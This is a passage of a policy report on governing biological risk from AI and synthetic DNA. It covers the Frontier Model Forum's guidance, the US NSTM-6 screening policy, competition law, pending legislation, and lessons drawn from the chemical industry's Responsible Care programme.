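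A system card also describes a model only at its launch. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers after release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, repeatedly gives them 542 questions, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. Between 6 October and 5 November, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57%. This was a big improvement for biologists, but they would not have learned of it from the original system card.

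### Rules that companies write for themselves

The Forum is open to objection because the companies under scrutiny fund it, govern it and write its guidance. The threshold paper's argument is partly circular because the consensus it reports comes from comparing Forum members' own documents. The companies could all release models sooner under a looser threshold, so they share an interest in not making it too strict.

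The best argument for developers writing their own guidance is that they have knowledge nobody else has, because they test unreleased models and see how people try to misuse released ones. The Forum also consults outside experts and is open about what its papers leave unsettled. The papers contain no pass-fail thresholds, which leaves little for a self-interested member to weaken but also few requirements that a careless member could break.

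Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that there should be clear triggers for action before a crisis. The Forum's threshold is a kind of trigger, but each company decides whether anything has crossed it.

Nobody at the Forum is known to check those decisions. Applicants have to provide evidence of their safety processes, but the published criteria don't mention any later review. The gene synthesis companies' consortium has the same weakness. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* warns that there are few processes for carefully judging whether a model has become dangerous, and that biological ability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability. SecureBio has received money from the AI Safety Fund for a test of practical virology knowledge,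 so the companies are at least paying for some of the measurement that critics say is missing.

Individual members can go further than the Forum requires. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers are to examine its periodic risk reports almost in full and publish their disagreements, including any about the company's redactions. A trust that helps govern the company must approve the choice of reviewers. About once a year, another outside party is to check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These provisions are closer to verification than anything in the Forum's papers, but they are one company's commitments, which it can change. Anthropic amended the policy five times between February and July 2026.

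The Forum's members are all American, and the developers outside it include SpaceX's AI business and every Chinese developer. The paper on safeguards acknowledges that members' protections may become obsolete if other companies train equally capable models without such protections, and it gives this as a reason for outside measures such as DNA screening.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. Gene synthesis companies face the same dilemma over screening.

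The practical change for biological weapons may be modest so far, because Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing protections against novices. It also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. For example, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, provided it can do so at similar cost. Such promises could spread good practice without a central rule, as long as companies can see what their rivals are doing.

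### What competition law allows

Companies that watch their rivals and respond are on safer legal ground than companies that make agreements with them. US competition law lets each developer be as cautious as it likes, but it restricts agreements between competitors, especially those that limit what customers can buy. Good intentions are a poor defence for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

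Most of the content of the Forum's biology papers looks fairly safe by this standard. For example, customers don't lose access to any product when six companies agree on what to call a red-team exercise. An agreement not to release any model above the novice threshold until all six had approved its safeguards would be a far stronger safety rule, but it would also be an agreement among leading suppliers to keep products off the market. Exchanging information carries a similar risk. A warning about a flaw in a safeguard is easy to defend, but a rival could also use detailed results for an unreleased model to learn what its developer plans to release and when.

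The 2004 statute that gives some protection to standards bodies would probably not help the Forum much, because the Forum's procedures fall short of its requirements. The Forum's members make up its board, its biology group meets in private, and the Forum has published no appeals process for its papers.

The risk of a lawsuit is real. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, three of which belong to the Forum. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit is not about the Forum's biology papers, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer papers that describe and suggest over papers that commit anyone to anything. The Forum gives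 good scientific reasons for leaving so much open, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributes.

The companies disagree about whether they need a waiver from competition law to work together on safety. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked competition lawyers and economists about the issue in *AI and Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to cover shared definitions and warnings about flaws, but a joint promise to hold back a model that had crossed a biological threshold would be much harder to protect without a change in the law.

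## How voluntary DNA screening became a US purchasing rule

DNA providers compete with one another and couldn't safely agree among themselves to turn away customers, but they could ask the government to require it of everyone, and they did. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that meet federal screening standards. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Much of what it requires of providers was already in the industry's own protocol. The main change is that the government, not the industry, will decide which sequences are dangerous and whether a company screens well enough.

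### Guidance that companies could ignore

According to Epstein and colleagues, an official biosecurity advisory board recommended in December 2006 tying federal research funding to the use of DNA companies that screen orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead. The health department's draft of November 2009 covered only double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs. Some commenters thought that minimum was too short, and others called it arbitrary. The department agreed that it was arbitrary, and its final version, in October 2010, recommended screening every order of double-stranded DNA with methods able to find a dangerous stretch of 200 base pairs inside a longer order.

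The department rejected commenters' request for a federal database of sequences of concern, saying that nobody could yet compile one that companies could apply consistently. Instead, it told companies to check orders against the organisms and toxins already on federal control lists. It also declined to give customers a way to appeal refused orders, because companies already refuse orders for many reasons.

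The J. Craig Venter Institute's 2015 study of compliance revived the purchasing idea. Federal grantees and contractors bought a very large share of the double-stranded DNA sold in the United States, and the study argued that requiring them to buy only from compliant companies "would create a strong incentive" to screen.

White House officials began a revision in 2018, but it stalled, and the health department restarted it in August 2020 by asking for public comments. Commenters said a federal database of sequences would be one of the best ways to cut the cost of screening. The final guidance, issued in October 2023, lowered the minimum length for screening to 50 nucleotides. It also covered RNA, single-stranded DNA, benchtop synthesisers and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, and made recommendations to buyers as well as sellers. But the department still offered no list of sequences,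 and encouraged "industry consortia" and others to develop one. The SBRC formed in 2024 with roughly that purpose.

### A requirement that relied on self-attestation

President Biden's order on AI, also from October 2023, called for making screening a condition of federal funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. In it, the office anticipated that other research funders might adopt the same requirements.

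After comments from users, the office changed the definition of a sequence of concern before issuing the final text that September. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. The final version covered a gene from such an organism only if the gene was known to contribute to disease or toxicity. A 2A peptide from a regulated virus would probably have needed review under the first version but not the second.

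Providers attested to their own compliance. Twist Bioscience (2024), for example, signed a statement on 16 September 2024 that it "adheres to all requirements" of the framework, followed by a list of its practices. Biden's order had directed NIST to write specifications for good screening and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither had finished when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, so buyers could not check whether a provider's statement was true.

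In May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement. The order, which Rutgers quotes in its guidance to researchers, called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" and gave officials 90 days to produce the new text. It also called for a plan to extend screening beyond federally funded research, due by November 2025. Officials missed both deadlines. Meanwhile, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who didn't know which rules applied. Some thought the 2023 guidance still stood, while others thought the framework had replaced it before being withdrawn.

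### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, technologists and former officials urged Congress to make screening mandatory. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* called for a law covering companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Providers would also keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed.

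The letter's signatories describe the evidence on present-day threats from AI as "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This probably helped attract people who disagree about much else. Kevin Esvelt and James Diggans of the IGSC both signed the letter, although the IGSC had disputed Esvelt's test of DNA providers.

The AI executives could support a screening law at little expense because its costs would fall mainly on DNA companies and their customers. The same is true of NSTM-6, which the Congressional Research Service notes does not necessarily place any duties on developers of AI models or biological design tools.

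There is no good evidence that the letter produced the November policy. The signatories had asked Congress for a law, whereas the White House was completing, 15 months late, a task that Trump had set in May 2025.

### Buying DNA under the new policy

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a 300-letter piece of DNA in November 2027. The laboratory first looks for the provider on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will maintain this list with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

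The provider verifies the customer and sends the sequence to a screener, the policy's term for whoever runs the sequence check. NIST must have verified that screener. If the screener flags the order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The provider follows up with the customer and makes its own report if it cannot resolve the concern. It keeps the records, including exchanges with the customer, until at least November 2035.

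Screening applies to orders of 50 nucleotides or more. The policy covers organisations that receive federal life sciences money, whether directly or through another grantee.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers. The 2024 framework addressed who could buy one, but an owner can print DNA for years after the sale. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that new machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Laboratories may use them offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

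The penalties NTI describes fall on recipients of federal money, who can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years if they violate the policy. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university therefore has good reason to block purchases from unlisted providers centrally instead of trusting each laboratory to check. A provider that fails to comply would presumably be removed from the list and lose every customer spending federal research money.

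### What changes from the industry's protocol

The third version of the IGSC's protocol dates from September 2024, so it is the natural comparison.

| | IGSC protocol, 2024 | NSTM-6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Member companies, by choice | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and providers that want to sell to them |
| Orders to screen | Gene orders; the IGSC has also recommended screening pools of short strands since 2020 | DNA and RNA orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
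| Who screens | The company, with software it chooses and human review of matches | A screener that NIST has verified |
| List of dangerous sequences | The IGSC's own database of regulated pathogens, alongside public databases | A list and an algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Customer checks | Identity details for everyone; closer checks for regulated sequences | Customer verification as a condition of listing |
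| Reporting | By the company; accounts differ on whether it must | By the screener for flagged orders, and by the provider for unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least eight years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Mainly concerns orders placed with a company | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Outside testing | Before joining; no known retest | NIST tests both screeners and providers |
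| Penalty | None in law | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

Some of the policy's firmest numbers come from industry practice or match it. Since 2009, the IGSC has asked companies to keep records for eight years, as the policy does, and ISO's standard sets the same minimum length for screening, 50 DNA letters.

The larger changes are in reporting and testing. Under NSTM-6 the screener reports a flagged order directly, so a provider reluctant to report a customer no longer decides whether the authorities learn of the order. The drawback is that the authorities will also receive reports about many innocent scientists. NIST is to standardise reporting timelines and procedures, and the effects will depend heavily on how much detail it requires about orders that providers have already cleared.

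NIST's tests will include red-teaming. Repeated tests could make up for the IGSC's lack of retesting, but NTI does not say how often NIST will test.

### Who writes the list

Maintaining the list of sequences of concern is the most important job to pass from industry to government. Without a federal list, companies made their own, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned that a buyer refused by one company might succeed at another. A federal list removes that difference between companies for the orders it covers. It also gives a company a clear answer if a regulator later asks why it shipped an order.

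NIST now has to settle questions that the industry could not, including how to label the many sequences that SBRC members still dispute. It could adopt the SBRC's labels where members agree and concentrate on the rest. DNA companies and toolmakers would then still have written much of the list, but a public agency would have to approve it. Labeling every sequence itself would make NIST more independent of the companies it tests, but the work would be hard to finish by October 2027.

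It is unclear how far the policy recognizes earlier standards. The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions neither ISO 20688-2 nor the SBRC, but NIST knows the ISO standard well because it led the American advisory group to the committee that wrote it. Before the policy came out, Mehta and Hopkins wanted US purchasing rules to build on that standard so that a provider could use one certificate in several countries. But the standard's screening clauses are loose, so NIST would have to add a good deal to them.

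The IGSC's response is also unknown. On 16 November the Congressional Research Service wrote that how the consortium would interpret the policy and incorporate it into its protocol had "yet to be determined". The consortium last revised the protocol after the 2024 framework, so it may revise it again in 2027. The IGSC's database may matter less to members that sell mainly to federally funded laboratories, though it would still be useful for other orders and in other countries.

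### Why companies asked for regulation

In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA company's representative asked for national standards, oversight and "real consequences" for providers that ignore them. One obvious reason is that paying for screening puts companies at a disadvantage, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) and, according to NTI, the preamble to NSTM-6 both note.

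Companies also want to know what is expected of them. AEI's report on screening, co-written with Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws on interviews with providers and with scientists who buy DNA. Nearly all of them said the biggest cost of screening came from uncertainty about what was "good enough". Providers didn't know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders would need extra paperwork.

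A single national rule would also spare companies from following different rules in different states. In 2021 Maryland legislators proposed certifying providers and fining uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology trade association objected that this was a matter for federal regulation, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. Legislators in New York and California have since introduced their own bills.

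These motives are compatible with wanting a fair market, but large companies might also favour a rule because their smaller competitors would struggle to afford it. Whether small companies are at a disadvantage depends on whether the cost is fixed or charged per order. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every provider $300,000 a year in staff and paperwork. A company with 300,000 orders a year would pay $1 an order, while one with 3,000 would pay $100. If each could instead pay an outside screener $2 an order, the small company would not have this disadvantage.

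AEI's report argues that capture by incumbents is unlikely. About four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market, where the savings from large-scale manufacturing deter newcomers more than screening does. Many smaller companies sell long or difficult sequences at prices that make screening a minor expense, and free screening software is available. The report also suggests lighter paperwork for start-ups that already work closely with each customer.

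This account of the market is reasonable, though it comes from supporters of a mandate. Its weak step is to treat the extra burden as minimal because companies selling to federally funded researchers already had to screen. When the report came out in January 2026, the government had withdrawn the old requirement and had not yet issued the new one.

The signatures on the open letter are modest independent evidence about motive, and they fit a wish for equal costs better than a plan by incumbents to exclude small rivals. If a mandate mainly served the largest companies, their leaders would probably be prominent among the signatories. Twist's leaders signed, but IDT's only signatory was a bioinformatics scientist, and no one signed from GenScript or Thermo Fisher. The heads of two young companies, Ansa Biotechnologies and Ribbon Bio, also signed. The evidence is limited because a missing signature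 may mean only that a company's lawyers advised against signing.

Companies that sell screening may be the clearest commercial winners. NSTM-6 guarantees demand for verified screeners, and the chief executive of Aclid, which sells screening software, was among the letter's signatories. Mehta and Hopkins want the government to go further and support American screening companies with tax incentives and export finance. They argue that a larger screening market would help small DNA providers, which could then buy screening instead of building it. That would work if NIST verified several competing screeners, preferably including free ones. If it verified only two or three, small providers could have to pay whatever those charged.

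So far the case for equal costs looks stronger than the case for capture. But NIST has yet to write the detailed standards, where an established company could most easily gain an advantage without anyone outside the industry noticing.

### Buyers and machines outside the policy

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers a *Science* news story in which three American researchers welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University, who had signed the open letter, called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. But NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and he was unsure it would get the money. The policy comes into force in stages over 340 days, and NTI points out that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

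Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some of its wording vague and was concerned about its exemption for pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. He expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. He also objected that it covers only researchers with federal funding, and he hoped providers would respond by screening all their customers.

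Some providers will probably screen all their orders, because running separate systems for covered and other orders is inconvenient, but nothing requires them to. NTI quotes language in the policy that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders" but finds no mechanism for achieving this. A provider that sells only to private customers can still save money by not screening.

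Nobody seems to know what share of orders this leaves out, because the usual estimate of work done without federal funding measures pathogen research, not DNA sales. Drug companies are among the largest buyers of synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and they pay for much of it themselves. Some may require screening anyway, as AstraZeneca has.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories. The policy's controls apply to new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for older ones. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) describe securing these machines as necessary to the strategy of their employer, the funder Sentinel Bio. As far as they could tell, nobody was working on this full-time.

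Gronvall also noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Even Sentinel Bio accepts that technical advances could make screening less dependable than its supporters had hoped.

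The policy partly covers foreign trade. A Chinese or European company that wants to sell to federally funded American researchers must qualify for the list. This could matter a good deal, because only one Chinese gene synthesis company had attested to the 2024 framework, according to AEI's report. But the policy does not require American providers to screen orders from foreign customers without US federal funding, though export controls may still apply.

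### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A law could cover these private and foreign sales, and it would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, an executive policy that a later administration can change as easily as Trump changed Biden's.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. It would require every provider selling to American customers to screen, and would establish audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, would create the list of sequences of concern. Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks are among the companies that have endorsed screening legislation. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

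Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. Bills still pending at the end of this Congress lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI's preferred version would apply to providers, resellers and machine makers, and to their American and foreign customers. Under it, Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years.

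The European Union may make screening mandatory before the United States does. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU. National authorities would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

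Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. Its more practical recommendations include having providers ask customers to update their information every 18 months. New Zealand's government included a screening mandate in a wider gene technology bill, which has stalled because of a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms. China and India had no national screening policy when Mehta and Hopkins surveyed the field, although the large Chinese providers BGI and Tsingke Biotech take part in the IGSC.

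## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the seven cases, only the purchasing rule of November 2026 carries a legal penalty, and only the repair of the screening software has measurements from before and after.

| Case | Who decides | Who is absent | Kind of text | How precise it is | Who checks | Cost of ignoring it | Measured effect on practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE's life-sciences group | Volunteers, overseen by IEEE SA | No sign of DNA providers or AI developers | Planned surveys, none published | Nothing to follow | Nobody | None | None found |
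| IGSC protocol | Member companies | Non-members; associate members may have no vote | Industry protocol | Firm on steps and records, loose on judging customers | The IGSC, before a company joins | No legal penalty; perhaps loss of membership | In a disputed test, members shipped about as often as non-members |
| ISO 20688-2 | National standards bodies | Companies have no vote of their own | Formal standard | Loose; two consortia are adding detail | No certifier for screening; voluntary tests exist | None, unless a buyer requires it | Not measured |
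| Repair of screening tools | A small team that Microsoft assembled | Most providers, and the public | Software fixes, and data under managed access | Exact | The team, by retesting the tools | The flaw stays in the provider's software | Tools missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work; uptake unknown |
| Protein designers' pledge | The scientists who wrote and signed it | Their employers, and scientists who did not sign | Signed pledge | Mostly vague, clearer on buying DNA | Nobody | None beyond reputation | Not measured |
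| Frontier Model Forum's guidance | Six American AI companies | Chinese developers and other rivals | Guidance papers | Shared definitions, no pass mark | Each company judges itself | None known | No sign of change in the two members' thresholds that can be compared |
| US purchasing rule (NSTM-6) | The White House and federal agencies | Buyers without federal money, whom it does not cover | Condition of federal funding | Firm on lengths and records; NIST has yet to write the tests | NIST | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | None yet; full effect in October 2027 |

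The texts tend to get vaguer as more people have to agree on them. Microsoft's small team could specify a software fix exactly, while ISO's national bodies agreed only to recommend screening. The SBRC is a partial exception, since it has more than 30 member organisations but can still rule on individual sequences because it leaves the disputed ones open.

A formal process has not brought stricter checks either. ISO 20688-2 went through the most demanding procedure of the six non-governmental cases, yet nobody certifies a company's screening against it. The IGSC wrote its protocol in private but does test its applicants.

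### A small circle of authors and funders

Many of the same people appear in several cases. James Diggans of Twist chairs the IGSC, helped repair the screening tools, signed the protein designers' list of supporters and sits on NTI's forum on AI and biology. Tessa Alexanian worked on the same repair and on the SBRC's rubric while at IBBIS. In November 2026 she moved to Sentinel Bio to run its DNA security programme. Sentinel Bio matches SBRC members' fees.

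The overlap extends to the literature on screening. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents screening as an effective control measure. Two of its four authors worked for IBBIS, which makes a screening tool. The paper may well be right, but there are few assessments of screening by people who have no part in it.

There are good reasons for the overlap. Few people understand both the biology and the software, and the private repair depended on people who already trusted each other. It probably also helps to explain why separate bodies arrived at the same figures, such as eight years for keeping records. Nor do insiders always agree, as the IGSC's public quarrel with Kevin Esvelt over the 1918 influenza orders shows. The danger is that they share a blind spot. Most of them build or run screening software, which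 may be part of the reason that standards for checking sequences are so far ahead of standards for checking customers. (Sequences are also much easier to test.)

Funding comes from a similarly small group. DNA companies fund the IGSC and AI companies fund the Forum, because members get something for their fees. Philanthropies fund much of the work that no company would profit from. Sentinel Bio supports the SBRC, the pledge, NTI's managed access framework and Epoch AI's surveys of safeguards, while Founders Pledge provides IBBIS's core funding. IEEE's life-sciences group had no visible funder and produced no visible result, but one failure isn't enough to conclude that a lack of money was the reason.

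A funder this central influences what counts as success. According to Monrad and colleagues, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. These targets are sensible and more concrete than anything in the pledge. But Sentinel Bio also says it would give less priority to measures it has long championed if technology overtook them. That policy is reasonable for a funder, but for a body like the SBRC, whose funding ran only to the end of 2026, it means one donor's decision could leave a widely used rubric with no one to maintain it.

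Few small firms participate, probably in part because a company with ten employees can't easily send one of them to a year of meetings. China is represented more by its universities and non-profits than by its companies. Researchers at Peking University signed the pledge, and Concordia AI helps run NTI's group on testing. BGI and Tsingke take part in the IGSC, but the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese member.

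Poorer countries are the least visible. Most of the people who now decide which sequences nobody should make are American or European, though there are some efforts to involve poorer countries. IndiaBioscience reports that EBRC and the Indian Institute of Science held a two-day workshop on screening in Bengaluru in February 2026, with scientists, officials and companies.

Their absence affects the rules, as IBBIS's trouble with email checks in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa showed. It also means that a buyer who has been refused can still find a careless provider.

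### What Chinese, Indian and Western bodies could agree on

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) is evidence that disagreement with Western organisations about the risks does not explain why Chinese ones are missing. INHR, a non-profit with a branch in Geneva, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The dialogue's working group on AI and biology, set up in May 2024, later met in Geneva, in Shanghai and online.

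The result was 20 recommendations, published in December 2025 with 14 endorsers. The endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United Services Institution of India, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a trade organisation with roots in Guinea. INHR has also circulated a version with 15 endorsers, which adds groups from Hong Kong and Belgium but omits the Russian university.

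The endorsers agreed that governments should establish screening policies covering DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines. They support safety tests before AI models are deployed, with thresholds based on what a model can do, and tests of models working together with robots and other tools. They also agreed that nobody should confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so would create something dangerous, and that researchers should use safe stand-ins in those cases.

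The wording gets more cautious where the interests of countries or companies diverge. The text recommends that governments "establish" screening policies, but only that they "consider" when regulation of openly released models might be appropriate. It also recommends that they hold dialogues to investigate possible treaties. It contains no list of sequences, no numerical threshold, no deadline and no provision for one country to check another.

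Agreement was also easy, because the recommendations are addressed to governments and the endorsers promise nothing about their own conduct. No major DNA provider or leading AI developer is on the list. CNAS experts helped with the drafting, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing documents, and the working group's members took part as individuals. The endorsers are also less independent of one another than their locations suggest. Founders Pledge funded both the dialogue and IBBIS, which endorsed the result, as did Sentinel Bio.

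Even so, the text shows that experts in China, India and the West can agree on what to worry about and some remedies if they keep to global disasters. The absence of Chinese companies from the other cases therefore needs a different explanation, such as who sent the invitations or what the companies would have to give up to join.

### Four kinds of effect

Claims about a norm's effect often mix up four steps: a provider signs a code, rewrites its own policy to match, treats orders differently as a result, and thereby prevents someone from making a weapon. Each step can happen without the next.

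Evidence of signing is plentiful. The pledge has 186 signatories, the IGSC has about 40 members, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept a list of companies that had attested to the 2024 federal framework. There is little evidence of how the pledge's commitments have been carried out, apart from the meetings its organisers have held. For ISO 20688-2, there is not even a public count of the companies that follow it.

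Changes in written policy are also fairly easy to find, but harder to attribute. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have a biological threshold in their safety frameworks, but those frameworks existed before the Forum described them. Among DNA providers, Eurofins Genomics told customers about the 2024 framework in its *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance* and warned that the requirements for short strands of DNA would become stricter in October 2026. By that date, the framework had still not been replaced, although Trump had ordered a replacement in May 2025. The notice shows that the company told its customers about a federal framework, but not how it handled orders.

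Evidence of changed conduct is much rarer. It is strongest for the repair, because the team ran the same sequences through the software before and after. Toolmakers in the SBRC also updated their programs to match the SBRC's decisions. Both changes were to software, which anyone with access can test again. A test with influenza fragments found hardly any difference between the IGSC's members and other companies. NSTM-6 is too recent to have changed much.

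No case has direct evidence of reduced risk. Attempts at misuse seem too rare for a decline to be detectable, and an attacker who gave up would not report it. The repair comes closest, since it closed most of a known gap, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have used it. Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 also measure conduct. Conduct is probably the right thing to measure, as long as nobody presents a high score as proof of safety.

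### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record of regulating itself, and far better data. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Jennifer Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Gene synthesis could be described that way after *The Guardian* bought its piece of smallpox DNA.

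In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that was compulsory for its members. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the end of the 1990s it had not expelled any member for falling short.

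King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. Large American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected from a facility of that size in the same branch of the industry, so that members wouldn't look dirty simply because they were big.

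Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership didn't help than that it did harm. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start.

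Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully reported large cuts that Responsible Care did not cause. The same caution applies when a DNA company or an AI developer cites its own improvement as evidence that a voluntary code works.

Results for accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The contrast with pollution may be partly because an explosion is very expensive for the company that has it, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

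From 2005 the programme required members to get certified by an outside body. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping to improve the programme. He also argues that successful programmes usually have impartial checks and some outside threat to discipline members.

The certification itself has been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies measured the effect of adding certification, so they don't contradict the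 finding that membership had already reduced accidents. A likely weakness is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking how much waste is left.

The industry did benefit from the programme. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after the industry's major crisis, but that this harm lessened once the programme was in place. A code can therefore protect an industry's reputation whether or not it changes what the public cares about.

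### How far the comparison carries over

Large companies lead Responsible Care, the IGSC's protocol and the Forum's guidance. In all three, members report mostly on themselves, and competition law discourages the group from punishing anyone. King and Lenox found that poor performers had an incentive to join Responsible Care because membership made them look like everyone else. The IGSC is better protected against this, since applicants must show that they can screen. But a company that let its standards slip after joining would be as hard to spot as a polluter in Responsible Care.

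The disappointing results of certification are a warning for part of NSTM-6. NIST plans to test what screening software and providers catch, which is more like measuring emissions than inspecting a procedure. Customer screening, however, is closer to the chemical case, because an auditor can see that a provider collects forms and checks addresses and still not know whether its staff would recognise a dishonest buyer.

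King and Lenox also suggested having "informed outsiders" impose the penalties. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body backed by a strong federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The IGSC could now play a similar role alongside NIST if it retested its members and shared the results.

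The press and campaigners can act as informed outsiders on pollution because emissions data are public. This is harder to copy in biosecurity. One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is that attackers can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. Publishing every provider's score would reward the careful ones and embarrass the rest, but it would also show attackers which providers to try. Even a public list of approved suppliers reveals a little of this. Outsiders will probably have to rely on an official body that sees the results and doesn't publish them all, so that body's independence matters a good deal.

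### How common enforcement is in AI's voluntary rules

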